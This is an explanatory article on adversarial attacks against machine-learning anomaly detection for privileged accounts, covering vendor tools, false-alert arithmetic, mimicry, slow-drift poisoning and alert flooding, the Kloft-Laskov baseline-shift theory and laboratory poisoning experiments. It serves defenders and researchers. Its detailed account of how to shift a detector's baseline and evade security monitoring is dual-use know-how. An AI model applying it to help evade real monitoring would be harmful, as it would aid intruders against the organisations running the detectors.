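# Adversarial attacks on AI-based anomaly detection for privileged accounts, and the defences against them

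## Privileged accounts and the systems that learn their normal behaviour

A privileged account can change systems, permissions or sensitive data that ordinary users cannot. It may belong to a person, such as a company's server administrator, or to a program, such as the one that backs up the databases every night. Many organisations monitor these accounts with machine-learning software that learns how each account usually behaves and raises an alert when the account departs from that pattern. An adversarial attack on this kind of detection is an attempt to misuse a privileged account without triggering a useful alert. The attacker may make the misuse resemble ordinary work or gradually change what the software treats as ordinary. Defenders respond by hardening the detector and by using controls that do not depend on it.

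The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *privileged account* as "a system account with the authorizations of a privileged user". Its glossary entry for *privileged access account holder* describes that user as someone authorised, "and therefore trusted", to perform security-relevant functions that ordinary users are not authorised to perform. NIST's examples include local administrator accounts for one machine, domain administrator accounts for a whole network, and emergency accounts. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *AC-2(7) Privileged User Accounts*, a security control for the university's own systems, lists managing encryption keys and other people's accounts, as well as running databases, networks and websites, as privileged work. Programs also hold many privileged accounts, usually called service accounts, and CyberArk, which makes security software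 for privileged accounts, now counts AI agents among the holders.

### Where behaviour analytics sits

Privileged access management (PAM) tools store privileged credentials, grant their use, and record and monitor the sessions. *Privileged Account Management for the Financial Services Sector*, a 2018 draft by Waltermire, Conroy and colleagues that NIST stopped developing in 2022, describes a representative set of components. They include a password vault, a filter that allows or denies particular commands (such as formatting a disk), multifactor authentication, an access log, and separation of duties, which keeps one person from controlling every step of a sensitive task. Typically, an administrator asks the vault for access to a server, and the PAM system opens the session through a gateway and records the screen and keystrokes.

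*Privileged access monitoring*, a guide from the security vendor Vectra AI, distinguishes session management, which records privileged sessions, from detection, which uses those records to identify when something is wrong. This detection is usually called user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA), software that learns the usual activity of accounts and machines and scores departures from it. According to IEEE's *User Behavior Analytics*, the field emerged in the early 2010s, when organisations found that guarding the network's edge did little against threats working through legitimate accounts.

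Some UEBA products work directly with the vault. Delinea's *Privileged Behavior Analytics Administrator Guide* (2024) describes a cloud service that receives the event log of the company's vault, Secret Server. The vault uploads the name, folder and permissions of each stored credential, but not the password. *Cyberark Privileged Threat Analytics*, from the search and analytics company Elastic, describes a comparable CyberArk tool that monitors the privileged accounts CyberArk's own platform manages and can send its findings to a central log system. Other products work from the central log system. Microsoft Sentinel and Elastic's security software read sign-in records, cloud activity and operating-system events from across an organisation, whether or not a vault was involved.

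A detector's position affects what it can observe. A vault's event log shows who took out which credential, when, and from which address, but much less of what the person then did on the server. An attacker who obtained the password some other way may leave no entry in that log.

### From log entry to alert

Suppose a database administrator signs in from a hotel at two in the morning, retrieves a customer database password from the vault and runs four hundred queries. Each action leaves a log entry. According to Microsoft's documentation, Sentinel's behaviour analytics uses sign-in and audit logs, cloud administration records, and Windows events such as a successful login, the assignment of special privileges to a new session, or the start of a process.

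The software then turns the entries into features, which are values it can compare: the time, the source address and country, the device, the application, the resource accessed, and the number of commands or requests per hour. Elastic's *Privileged Access Detection* package runs 21 anomaly detection jobs over such features. One job looks for a spike in privileged commands by a user, another for a rare source address, and another for an unusual number of simultaneous sessions. A few features must be calculated first, such as the randomness of each Linux command line. According to Elastic's *Detecting privileged access activity*, the package measures this by the line's Shannon entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the fraction of the line that consists of character i. A line of one repeated character scores zero, and a line of eight different characters scores three bits. A user whose commands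 suddenly score much higher than usual may be running something unusually complex.

To determine whether four hundred queries is unusually many, a detector must compare that number with a baseline, its learned description of normal behaviour. The amount of history used to build the baseline varies. Elastic advises starting with two to three months of data, Delinea's service imports the previous 30 days by default, and IEEE puts the learning period at anywhere from two weeks to several months. Palo Alto Networks' *Analytics detection time intervals* distinguishes three periods: the activation period, which is the minimum history a detector needs before it can raise an alert; the training period, over which it computes the baseline; and the test period, which covers the recent activity it compares with that baseline. A new account or credential has too little history for a baseline, a problem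 called cold start. Rapid7's *Legacy Detection Rules* describes a baseline period for new users and machines before some rules apply to them, and Delinea's service by default keeps new users on a watch list until they have been active for 30 days.

An anomaly detector is a model that scores how unusual an event is. It usually learns from records that its designers assume to be mostly harmless, because labelled attacks are scarce. Yuan and Wu (2022), in *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection*, group the main methods by how they compute the score. Density models estimate how probable an event is under the normal data. One-class models draw a boundary around the normal data and measure how far outside it an event falls. Reconstruction models learn to compress and rebuild normal records, so a record they rebuild badly counts as unusual. Vendors tend to publish less about their methods than researchers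 do. Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)* describes a score from 0 to 10 that reflects how probable an activity is for a user, given the past behaviour of that user and their peers. Microsoft's newer reference for Sentinel's anomalies table describes a score from 0 to 1.

A threshold converts the score into an action. Delinea's customers set two, a lower one for warnings and a higher one for alerts, and can attach a response to each. The vault can make the user log in again, demand a second factor, require a colleague's approval for each credential, lock the user out, or begin recording the session without telling the user. Palo Alto Networks' detectors compute most of their thresholds, but its engineers preset some from statistics on malicious activity worldwide. Preset thresholds do not change with the customer's data, so an attacker cannot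 shift them by poisoning that data.

Finally, the baseline changes over time. Palo Alto Networks says its detectors constantly update because a customer's network is not static. Sentinel rebuilds the baseline each time it uses it, from the data within the look-back window. Every attack that works by changing the baseline exploits these updates.

### Whose normal behaviour?

The night-time session from the hotel may be unusual for this administrator but normal among database administrators, who get called out at night, and in a company with many travelling sales staff. Sentinel makes these three comparisons separately, with different windows for each. The table lists some of these windows, in days, from Microsoft's reference.

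| What the detector compares | First time for this user | Uncommon for this user | Uncommon among peers | Uncommon in the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action performed | 180 | 10 | 180 | 180 |
| Resource accessed | 180 | 10 | 180 | 180 |
| Country of connection | 90 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Device used to connect | 30 | 10 | 180 | 180 |
| Internet provider | 30 | 10 | 30 | 30 |

A baseline built from one account's history is the most sensitive to small changes. I think it is also the easiest to influence, because the account's user generates the data it is built from. The relevant quantity is the attacker's share of the detector's training data, often written as ν in the theoretical literature. If the detector trains on the last ten days of activity, an intruder who has been the sole user of a service account for those ten days has a share of 100%.

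Peers are harder to influence. Sentinel ranks a user's peers by shared security groups and mailing lists and keeps the top 20. It gives small groups more weight than large ones, because membership of a six-person database team indicates more about someone's job than membership of the all-staff list. An attacker has to act through the peers' accounts to shift the comparison, and if all 20 peers are equally active, one captured account contributes only 5% of the activity. But privileged jobs are often unique. The only person who runs the payroll system has no close peers, so the top 20 will be people who do other work.

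The organisation-wide baseline is the hardest for one account to shift, but it is also imprecise. An action that nobody in the company has performed for 180 days is worth investigating, yet a privileged account can do great damage with actions that some administrator performs every day. It therefore helps to combine comparisons. For example, one of Microsoft's sample searches looks for failed sign-ins from a country that is both new for the user and uncommon among the user's peers.

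Vendors' documentation shows how a detector is designed, including which records it reads and how far back they go, but not how often it makes mistakes.

### Why most alerts are false

Because attacks are rare, even a detector with a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alerts. If an organisation has 10,000 privileged sessions a day and its detector flags one harmless session in a thousand, a false positive rate of 0.1%, analysts receive about ten false alerts a day, or 70 a week. If one session a week is an attack and the detector catches 90% of attacks, they also receive an average of 0.9 true alerts a week, so about 1.3% of all alerts are real.

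In general, if π is the fraction of sessions that are attacks, d the fraction of attacks that the detector catches and f the false positive rate, the fraction of alerts that are real is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Because π is only one in 70,000 here, the share of alerts that are real depends almost entirely on the false positive rate, f. Catching every attack would increase that share only from 1.3% to 1.4%. Cutting f tenfold instead would increase it to about 11%. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could raise only one false alarm in roughly 78,000 harmless sessions.

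Running many detectors at once produces more false alerts. Nine of Elastic's 21 jobs monitor Windows. If each of the nine wrongly flagged one harmless session in a thousand, independently of the others, the 70 false alerts a week would become about 630. (These rates are illustrative rather than Elastic's own, and the true number would be lower because real jobs overlap.) Unsurprisingly, Elastic's *Spike in Privileged Command Execution by a User*, an older version of its documentation for one rule, gives the resulting alert low severity. In March 2026, Microsoft withdrew two of Sentinel's anomaly detections, both aimed at machine-generated domain names, because their results were of low quality.

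The obvious remedies for false alerts can also help attackers avoid detection. Elastic suggests exceptions for maintenance windows, known scripts and accounts that regularly perform administrative tasks. Each exception removes false alerts but also creates a gap in detection that an attacker who learns of it can use. Raising the threshold has a similar effect on every account at once. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, observe that anomaly detection in security needs very low rates of both missed attacks and false alarms, and that trying to achieve both leaves models open to adversarial attack.

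### The attacks

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks first by when they happen. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a model already in use so that the model misjudges it. For a privileged account, this means shaping an attack so that a trained detector scores it as normal. Mimicry is a form of evasion in which the intruder copies legitimate activity by working through the administrator's machine, during the administrator's usual hours and at the same pace.

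An intruder can mimic an account's normal behaviour only up to a point, because log entries record actions and an attack requires certain actions. Someone who wants the customer database must at some point read it. Much of the research on image recognition doesn't deal with this limit, since a researcher trying to fool an image classifier can change any pixel. Vassilev and colleagues make the general point that adversarial examples in cybersecurity have to respect the constraints of the application, and that methods carried over from images often produce examples that nobody could carry out. The protection this gives depends on how much the attacker's goal differs from the account's ordinary work, and may be very small for an account that copies the whole database every night.

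In a poisoning attack, the attacker feeds the detector activity during training that changes what it learns. Detectors of this kind keep retraining on fresh logs, so this can happen on any working day. Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and note later ones against spam filters and network anomaly detectors. In security monitoring, according to *Poison AI/ML Training for Evasion* from the US research organisation MITRE, a poisoned model may come to treat the attacker's behaviour as normal, or it may flag harmless patterns instead.

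A slow-drift attack poisons the data a detector learns from in small steps. The detector accepts each step as normal, and its baseline gradually moves towards the attack. For example, an account that usually reads a hundred customer records a day might read slightly more each week, until a number that would once have raised an alert falls within the normal range. Mathematical analysis gives some exact answers about how many steps this takes and whether a detector can be built to make that number impractical. NIST's taxonomy has no separate entry for slow drift, but it fits under data poisoning aimed at an integrity violation, which means making the model produce the answers the attacker wants.

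An attacker who floods analysts with false alarms has a different aim, closest to what the taxonomy calls an availability breakdown. The detector may still work perfectly, but the analysts cannot keep up with its alerts. At twenty minutes per alert, the 70 weekly false alerts in the example take about 23 hours to examine. If an attacker provokes another 700, the work grows to more than 250 hours and the share of alerts that are real falls to about 0.1%. The attacker can do this without touching the training data, by causing many odd but harmless events, or can use MITRE's second kind of poisoning to make ordinary work look suspicious.

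### Poisoning and ordinary change

Legitimate behaviour also changes over time, which is called concept drift. Elastic lists software updates, staff in training, and people who have just moved to a role with more privileges among the harmless causes of a spike in privileged commands. A detector that never updated would keep flagging the people who had changed roles for as long as they stayed in the new job.

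Concept drift and poisoning differ in who causes the change and why, and the logs record neither. An administrator who moves to a database project and an intruder who is working towards the same database can produce the same rise in logged activity. Updating the baseline often keeps false alerts down but quickly lets an attacker's activity into it, while freezing it makes poisoning harder but fills the queue with alerts about new projects. A statistical test on the activity alone can show that behaviour has changed, and perhaps that it changed suspiciously smoothly, but it cannot establish intent. Information from outside the activity log, such as an approved change request, a transfer in the personnel system, or a phone call to the administrator, can sometimes settle a case.

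### What the attacker knows and controls

NIST's taxonomy also classifies attackers by how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and may only be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. A gray-box attacker falls in between and might, for instance, know which features the model uses but not its settings. The taxonomy separately lists six capabilities an attacker may have. Almost any privileged account provides two of them, control of the data that the deployed model evaluates and, if the attacker stays long enough, control of part of the data it learns from.

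Someone who steals credentials begins as a black-box attacker, but at a greater disadvantage than that term suggests. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods can evade a classifier with fewer than a thousand queries, but those methods assume that each query returns a score or at least a verdict. The thief's queries are live actions on servers, and the verdict goes to an analyst. The thief can infer from a forced login or a lockout that a threshold has been crossed, but learns nothing from covert session recording. The thief also starts with a different device from the account's owner, usually a different address, and only a partial idea of what the owner does all day, although a privileged account often gives access to mail, tickets and logs that show this.

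Attackers may not need sophisticated methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of using the optimisation methods common in the research literature. This is weak evidence about privileged accounts, because classifying images is very different from analysing logs of administrator sessions, but it is a reason not to assume that real attackers behave like those simulated in laboratories.

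An insider with years of legitimate history has most of what the thief lacks. Insiders use their own devices at their usual hours, and the baseline may already include regular access to the data they mean to take. In that case, they don't need to imitate normal behaviour or poison the baseline. They may also know which maintenance windows carry exceptions and what got a colleague questioned last year. Some administer the monitoring system itself, which brings further capabilities from NIST's list within reach, such as control of the model or its source code. Separation of duties matters for this reason. A change in volume or destination may still give insiders away, for example if they copy in one evening what the job requires over a year, or send data somewhere new.

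The two attackers become more alike over time. A thief who goes unnoticed for months builds up a history on the stolen account, learns the owner's habits and contributes a growing share of the baseline. The length of an intrusion therefore matters as much to a detector's security as the intruder's skill, and a test that gives its simulated attacker one afternoon measures something different from a test that allows six months.

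## What theory says about shifting a learned baseline

The number of records a slow-drift attack needs depends on how the detector learns, and it can be calculated for one simple kind of detector. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses a detector that averages past records and flags any new record too far from the average. The paper deals with network traffic, so applying its results to privileged accounts takes further argument, and the results are much less reassuring there.

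### The detector and the attacker

The detector treats each record as a point with one coordinate per feature. For a privileged session, the coordinates might be the hour, the number of commands and the volume of data read. The detector computes the mean of its training points and accepts a new point only if it lies within a distance r of that mean. This is one of the simplest one-class models, but several intrusion detection systems have used it. The same rule can draw complicated boundaries if it uses a kernel, a function that compares points after transforming their features.

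The journal version of the same title (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) extends the results to kernels and states the assumptions. The detector starts from entirely harmless data, its radius never changes, and it learns only from points that it accepts. The attacker knows the algorithm, the training data and the current mean, and can add points but cannot alter or delete existing ones. Few real attackers know this much. A limit on how far a fully informed attacker can shift the mean also applies to them, but they will usually need more records to shift it as far.

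Kloft and Laskov measure an attack's progress by the relative displacement, D, which is the distance the mean has moved towards the attack divided by the detector's radius, r. Suppose an attack lies three radii from the original mean. The detector will accept it once the mean is one radius away, so the attacker has to move the mean two radii, which is D = 2.

The attacker moves the mean fastest by placing each point at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the attack. The detector would reject a point farther out without learning from it, and a point closer to the mean would shift it less.

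### What the detector remembers

Suppose first that the detector keeps every record it has ever accepted, starting with n harmless ones. The first attack point enters an average over n + 1 points and lies one radius from the mean, so it moves the mean by 1/(n + 1) of a radius. The second moves it by 1/(n + 2), and so on. After i attack points,

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

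The inequality holds because each term is smaller than the area under the curve 1/x over the preceding unit interval, and those areas add up to the logarithm. Solving for i gives a lower bound on the attacker's effort, i ≥ n(e^D − 1). The effort grows exponentially with the distance D because each new point has less weight in the average as more points are added.

Kloft and Laskov credit this result to Nelson and Joseph (2006) and give their own proof. *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) traces the analysis back to Nelson's 2005 thesis.

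Keeping everything makes it hard for a detector to follow ordinary change, so Kloft and Laskov turned to detectors that keep only a fixed number of records, n. Under what they call the average-out rule, the detector makes room for each new point by removing one point's worth of the current mean. If c is the mean and x the new point, the updated mean is c + (x − c)/n. An attack point at the edge therefore moves the mean by 1/n of a radius, however many came before it, and

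D = i/n.

The effort now grows only in proportion to the distance. The table compares the two rules for a detector that starts with 1,000 harmless records and an attacker who supplies every record after that.

| Displacement needed (D) | Attack points with full memory (at least) | Attack points with a fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | about 197 | 180 |
| 1 | about 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 | about 6,389 | 2,000 |
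| 3 | about 19,086 | 3,000 |

Full memory more than triples the attacker's work for the attack three radii away, but makes almost no difference for one just outside the boundary, because the exponential curve is nearly straight over short distances. Long memory therefore mainly protects against attacks that look very unlike the account's usual activity.

Most monitoring software with a look-back window drops its oldest records rather than subtracting a share of the mean. Kloft and Laskov note that their pessimistic conclusion still holds in that case. The attacker needs fewer points, however, because each one also pushes out an old harmless record that was holding the mean in place. On the same assumptions, 1,000 attack points fill the window and move the mean by about 1.7 radii, and moving it by two radii (D = 2) takes about 1,160 points instead of 2,000.

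Another rule discards the stored record most similar to the new one, to try to preserve variety in the window. In simulations with 100 initial points and between 2 and 100 features, the attack still progressed linearly. It sped up as the number of features grew, and with many features this rule was less secure than average-out.

Frequent retraining also makes a detector's baseline easier to shift. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) considers a full-memory detector that retrains in rounds and starts with no harmless data. Moving its mean by five radii takes at least 3,125 attack points over six rounds but only 199 over ten, and the minimum falls towards 55 as the number of rounds grows. Every attack point in a round must fit inside the existing boundary, so the attacker cannot exploit the shift caused by that round's earlier points until the detector retrains.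 A detector that updates after every record lacks this protection.

### When most of the data is harmless

The analysis so far assumes that the attacker supplies every new record. Kloft and Laskov next assumed that each new record comes from the attacker with probability ν, the attacker's share, and otherwise from harmless activity centred on the original mean. They again used the average-out rule.

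An attack point pushes the mean forward by 1/n of a radius. A harmless point pulls it back, on average, by D/n, because the farther the mean has moved, the farther it lies from the harmless records. The expected movement stops when the two forces balance, that is when ν = (1 − ν)D. The expected displacement therefore never exceeds

ν/(1 − ν).

An attacker who supplies 5% of the data can expect to move the mean by at most about 0.053 radii, however long the attack lasts. With a window of 1,000 records, the expected displacement reaches half that limit after about 730 new records, of which the attacker supplies 36 or 37. For an expected displacement of two radii (D = 2), the attacker would need to supply at least two thirds of the data.

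That last figure depends on the assumption, which Kloft and Laskov themselves call rather artificial, that the detector keeps learning from every harmless record, even after the boundary has moved far enough that it should reject some of them. In reality, rejected records would stop pulling the mean back. For a detector with one feature whose harmless values are spread evenly across the accepted range, the pull grows until D = 1, when the detector rejects half of all harmless records, and then weakens. An attacker with slightly more than 20% of the data, rather than two thirds, can overcome the pull at its strongest, and the drift speeds up from then on.

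Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to watch the false positive rate. If the detector starts rejecting more than a fraction α of harmless records, it returns to a safe earlier state and stops updating for a while. The expected displacement then cannot exceed

(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

With ν = 0.05 and α = 0.005, this gives a limit of about 0.058. The limit is higher than the earlier 0.053, despite the extra safeguard, because it no longer relies on the detector accepting every harmless record. It does assume that harmless data is symmetric along the direction of the attack. In the one-feature example, a false positive threshold of 0.5% would stop the updates when the mean had moved by a hundredth of a radius.

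### Tests on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested these results on ten days of web traffic at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute. They randomly drew 2,950 of the 145,069 requests as harmless data and generated 69 attacks from 20 known exploits. The detector described each request by the three-byte sequences it contained.

In the first experiment the attacker controlled all the new data. The detector started with 250 requests and, as each new one arrived, discarded the stored request most similar to it. The attacks succeeded after replacing between 2% and 35% of the original number, or at most about 88 requests. Progress was linear, as the theory predicts, but about half as fast as under the average-out rule. Kloft and Laskov attribute the slower progress to the approximations needed to turn ideal attack points into real requests. An attacker on a privileged account would face a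 similar problem, because a session can only contain commands that the server will run.

They then calculated the share of traffic an attacker would need for each exploit, using 1,000 training requests and a radius that gave a false positive rate of 0.1%. The critical shares ran from 5.5% to 15.2% and were above 13% for 15 of the 20 exploits. (The paper's text gives the range as 5 to 20 percent.) These shares are small because the exploits lay close to the boundary, between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside it. They are little help in estimating how much data an attacker would need for an action that looked very different from normal work.

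Kloft and Laskov calculated the critical shares from the formula, then tested two of them by simulating the attacks. For the most distant exploit, with a predicted critical share of 15.2%, the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. For the closest, with a predicted share of 5.5%, it failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6%. This close agreement suggests that the simplifying assumptions did little harm for small displacements. But the simulations drew harmless requests at random from a fixed pool, so legitimate behaviour could not change during the attack. They confirm the theory for a stable system with many independent users, which fairly describes a busy web server over a few days.

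### A baseline built from one account

The theorem's guarantee holds only if the detector keeps receiving harmless data that the attacker can neither outweigh nor alter. A baseline built from one privileged account's history may not receive such data, because the account often has only one user. This is an inference from the theorem, since Kloft and Laskov did not study accounts. It also assumes that the detector averages its data in roughly the way the theorem describes, and vendors publish too little about their methods to show how many detectors do.

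The table gives the limit ν/(1 − ν) for some illustrative cases, with Kloft and Laskov's assumption that harmless records always count.

| Attacker's share (ν) | Limit on expected D | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | One captured account among 20 equally active peers |
| 25% | 0.33 | Five captured accounts among those 20 |
| 50% | 1 | A thief who adds one session a night to a service account that runs one nightly job |
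| 90% | 9 | A thief who adds 18 sessions a week to an account that otherwise has two |
| 100% | none | An insider, or a thief using an abandoned account |

The limit does not apply to an insider, and the calculation returns to D = i/n. The detector's initial training data may not be clean either, because the insider may have produced it. A thief who takes over a dormant account starts with a clean history but soon supplies nearly all the new data. Capping the number of sessions would slow the thief down, but it would barely change the thief's share of the new data if the owner hardly uses the account.

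The window also holds few records. An administrator with 20 sessions a day takes 50 days to produce 1,000 records, and a nightly job takes almost three years. A ten-day window, like some of Sentinel's, holds ten records of that job. Under the average-out rule with n = 10, an attacker who controlled all the new activity would reach D = 2 with 20 records.

Monitoring false positives on the live account doesn't solve the problem, because if the attacker produces all the activity, the shifted detector has no legitimate sessions to reject. A single account also produces too few sessions to estimate the false positive rate quickly. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back for perhaps 24 hours to estimate this rate before learning from the data. Their web traffic averaged about 14,500 requests a day, so a rate of 0.5% would produce more than 70 false alarms in that time. At the same rate,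 an administrator with 20 sessions a day would produce about one every ten days.

Testing the detector on a fixed set of old sessions might work better. In their experiments, Kloft and Laskov measured false positives on harmless requests that they had set aside and that the attacker could not touch. A defender could likewise set aside verified sessions and check after each update that the detector still accepts them. Barreno and colleagues, who describe their proposed defences as speculative, suggest keeping a set of known intrusions and checking that the retrained detector still flags them. Neither check depends on the attacker's current share of the data, but the first requires sessions from before the attacker arrived, and the second requires examples that resemble the attack.

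By the same analysis, a baseline learned from a peer group is much harder to shift. One captured account among 20 equally active peers can move the group's mean by only about a twentieth of the group's radius. But a group's radius is larger than a single account's, because it has to cover everyone's habits. If it is ten times as large, a twentieth of it is half the single account's radius, and the attack may already lie inside the group's boundary without any poisoning. The theorem doesn't address this problem, because it limits only how far an attacker can move a baseline.

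The theorem limits the gradual displacement of a mean, so it doesn't apply to comparisons that don't use one, such as Sentinel's check for actions that are new for a user. An action is no longer new once the user's account has performed it, so the attacker has to get past any alert only the first time.

### The cost of a long memory

The same mathematics applies to honest users, so any rule that makes the mean slower to shift under attack makes it equally slow to adapt to legitimate changes in their work. Suppose the administrator with 20 sessions a day gradually takes on work that lies three radii from the old mean. The detector needs at least 6,389 sessions, or about 320 days, to adapt with full memory, and at least 2,000 sessions, or 100 days, with the fixed window.

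An abrupt change is worse because a detector that learns only from accepted records can't adapt to it. If the administrator switches to the new job overnight, every session falls outside the boundary, so the detector flags them all and learns from none until someone retrains it. Learning only from accepted records also doesn't keep out an attacker who shifts the baseline in small steps, since each step is accepted.

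Concept drift also weakens the guarantee, which assumes that the mean of harmless data stays fixed. If ordinary work moves that mean one radius towards the attack, an attacker who controls 5% of the data can expect the learned baseline to end up 1.053 radii from the original mean. Most of that movement would come from ordinary work, and the defender would have little reason to reverse it.

Barreno and colleagues describe a tension between building in prior knowledge, which limits how far an attacker can shift the baseline, and learning from data, which keeps the detector flexible. I don't think either Kloft and Laskov's theorem or the full-memory result removes this tension.

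Drift detectors, which look for changes in the data, may not help much either. In tests on traffic from networked devices, *Online AutoML* (2026) reports almost no overlap between a drift detector's alarms and poisoned records. In one case with 40% of the data poisoned, only one of 24 alarms coincided with a poisoned record. In experiments reported in *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026), monitors that measure a learned model's error in predicting what comes next missed artificial drift that oscillated evenly around zero. A classical test that adds up small deviations did no better, raising alarms more than 95% of the time when there was no drift. Neither result comes from account data, but both are reasons to doubt that a generic drift alarm would identify a patient intruder.

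### Theory for richer models

Modern detectors are often much more complicated than a mean with a radius, and later research has extended the guarantees in several directions. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who watches a model learn and adapts each poisoned record to its current state. Their rule for estimating a mean has the same form as average-out, but it replaces 1/n with a learning rate and adds random noise as a defence. They derive an upper limit on the long-run damage any such attacker can do, then choose the defence's settings by weighing that limit against accuracy on clean data. They also do this for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight boundary, and leave broader models to future work.

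*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) goes further by presenting guarantees for any model trained by the usual gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust the model to reduce its error. That would include many of the neural networks used to reconstruct normal records. The guarantee holds for an attacker who can change a bounded number of training records in any way, whereas Bose and colleagues assume that each record is poisoned with a fixed probability. Both therefore need a limit on how much the attacker contributes to the training data, and a single-user account may not provide one.

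Bhargava's Purdue University dissertation, *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, takes the defender's perspective and estimates the minimum number of poisoned records an unknown attack would be expected to need. For a privileged account, that number would be most useful when compared with the account's normal activity, since one account might generate two thousand records in a month and another only over its whole lifetime.

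Another option is to replace the mean with something harder to move. If 5% of the records are malicious and all lie far to one side, the median of bell-shaped data on one feature moves by only about 0.07 standard deviations, whereas a single extreme record can move an unfiltered mean any distance. The problem is harder with many features. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) explains that malicious records can then shift the mean considerably even when none of them can be picked out individually. Efficient methods now keep the error from growing with the number of features, but some error always remains, however much data the defender collects, because the attacker can add records that make two slightly different patterns of harmless behaviour produce exactly the same data.

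The source of a filter's baseline also matters. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) compares a filter that uses the true centre of the harmless data with one that estimates the centre from data the attacker may have poisoned. A detector that retrains on records it has accepted is the second kind. A detector whose baseline is fixed from verified sessions is closer to the first, at least until the administrator's job changes.

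Some of this theory resembles peer comparison. *Online Robust Mean Estimation* (2023) considers repeated estimates from sensors when fewer than half are faulty or hijacked, and *Robust Online and Distributed Mean Estimation Under Adversarial Data Corruption* (2022) shows how participants in a network can improve their estimates with data from their neighbours. A defender who treats each account in a peer group as a sensor gains protection as long as most of the accounts are honest and do similar work. For privileged accounts, the requirement of similar work is the harder one to meet.

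If at least half the data may be malicious, no method can guarantee a single accurate estimate. *List Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly Linear Time* (2020) describes how to return a short list of candidates instead, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to the truth. If only a tenth of the records are harmless, the list has about ten entries. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) improves the accuracy for spherical bell-shaped data, with a list whose length does not depend on the number of features. For a shared service account, such a list might contain both the legitimate program's routine and the intruder's, without showing which is which. If the intruder has supplied every record, the legitimate routine may not be on the list.

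## Laboratory experiments on poisoning and on cleaning training data

Several research groups have poisoned detectors in the laboratory and measured how much worse the detectors performed. Most of these detectors are more complicated than the mean and radius that Kloft and Laskov analysed, and most of the experiments also tested a remedy. The data came from a research network, internet delays, people's typing, a water treatment plant and computers under staged attack. None of the experiments used session records from privileged accounts, so applying the results to an administrator's sessions takes some care.

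### Poisoning a traffic detector

*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) tested a detector of traffic floods on Abilene, a US research network with 12 sites. The data covered six months of 2004 and all 144 combinations of entry and exit site, called flows. Each flow was measured every five minutes, or 2,016 times a week.

The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions in which data varies most. Much of a network's traffic rises and falls together, so four directions captured most of the variation on Abilene. The detector treats variation along those directions as normal. For each new measurement, it computes the residual, the part left after subtracting variation along those directions, and raises an alert if the residual's squared length exceeds a threshold. Every week it retrains on the previous week's traffic, after removing everything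 it flagged.

The simulated attacker wanted to knock a victim offline by flooding one flow with traffic. During the training week, the attacker sent extra traffic, or chaff, along the same flow to make its volume more variable. Because PCA finds the directions of greatest variation, the chaff tilted the normal directions towards that flow, and the later flood left a smaller residual.

Rubinstein and colleagues compared attackers with different amounts of knowledge. One knew nothing about the traffic and added chaff at random. Another knew the current traffic on a single link and added more chaff when that link was busy. The best-informed attacker knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and could add chaff anywhere. They call that much knowledge unrealistic, but included this attacker to find the limits of the attack.

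The detector missed 3.67% of floods when it trained on clean data. After one week of chaff that increased average traffic on the affected links by 10%, it missed 28% of floods from the attacker who could see one link and 38% from the one who could see everything. The 10% measures added traffic and can't be read as the attacker's share of the training records, ν, because the attacker altered existing measurements slightly instead of adding new ones. A 28% chance of success may be more useful to this attacker, who can send another flood five minutes later, than to a thief who may lose the stolen account after one failed attempt.

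In a slower version, called Boiling Frog, the attacker began with a little chaff and increased it every week. At 5% growth a week, the detector missed 50% of floods after three weeks. At 15%, it missed more than 70%. An attacker with one week to prepare had to increase average traffic by roughly 18% to reach the same 50% miss rate.

Rubinstein and colleagues had to run the slow attack on simulated traffic because the real traffic changed so much from week to week that the detector often performed poorly with no attacker present. Their simulation kept legitimate behaviour stable, which should have made detection easier, so the attack's success there is strong evidence that PCA is vulnerable. But the simulation doesn't show whether ordinary change would hide a slow attacker or undo the attacker's preparation. Anyone testing a detector on an administrator whose duties keep changing would face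 the same difficulty.

Some attacks needed no poisoning. Nelson's 2010 dissertation, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, which describes the same experiments in more detail, found that the detector was consistently weak on the two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles. Changes in their traffic lay mostly along the directions that the detector already treated as normal.

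### Replacing the mean with a median

The PCA detector is easy to poison because variance is very sensitive to extreme values. Rubinstein and colleagues' remedy, also called ANTIDOTE, measures spread by the median absolute deviation (MAD) instead:

MAD = median(|xᵢ − median(x)|).

Suppose five sessions contain 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 commands. The median is 12, the distances from it are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, and the MAD is 1. If an attacker raises the last count to 1,000, the median and the MAD don't change, but the standard deviation rises from about 1.6 to about 442.

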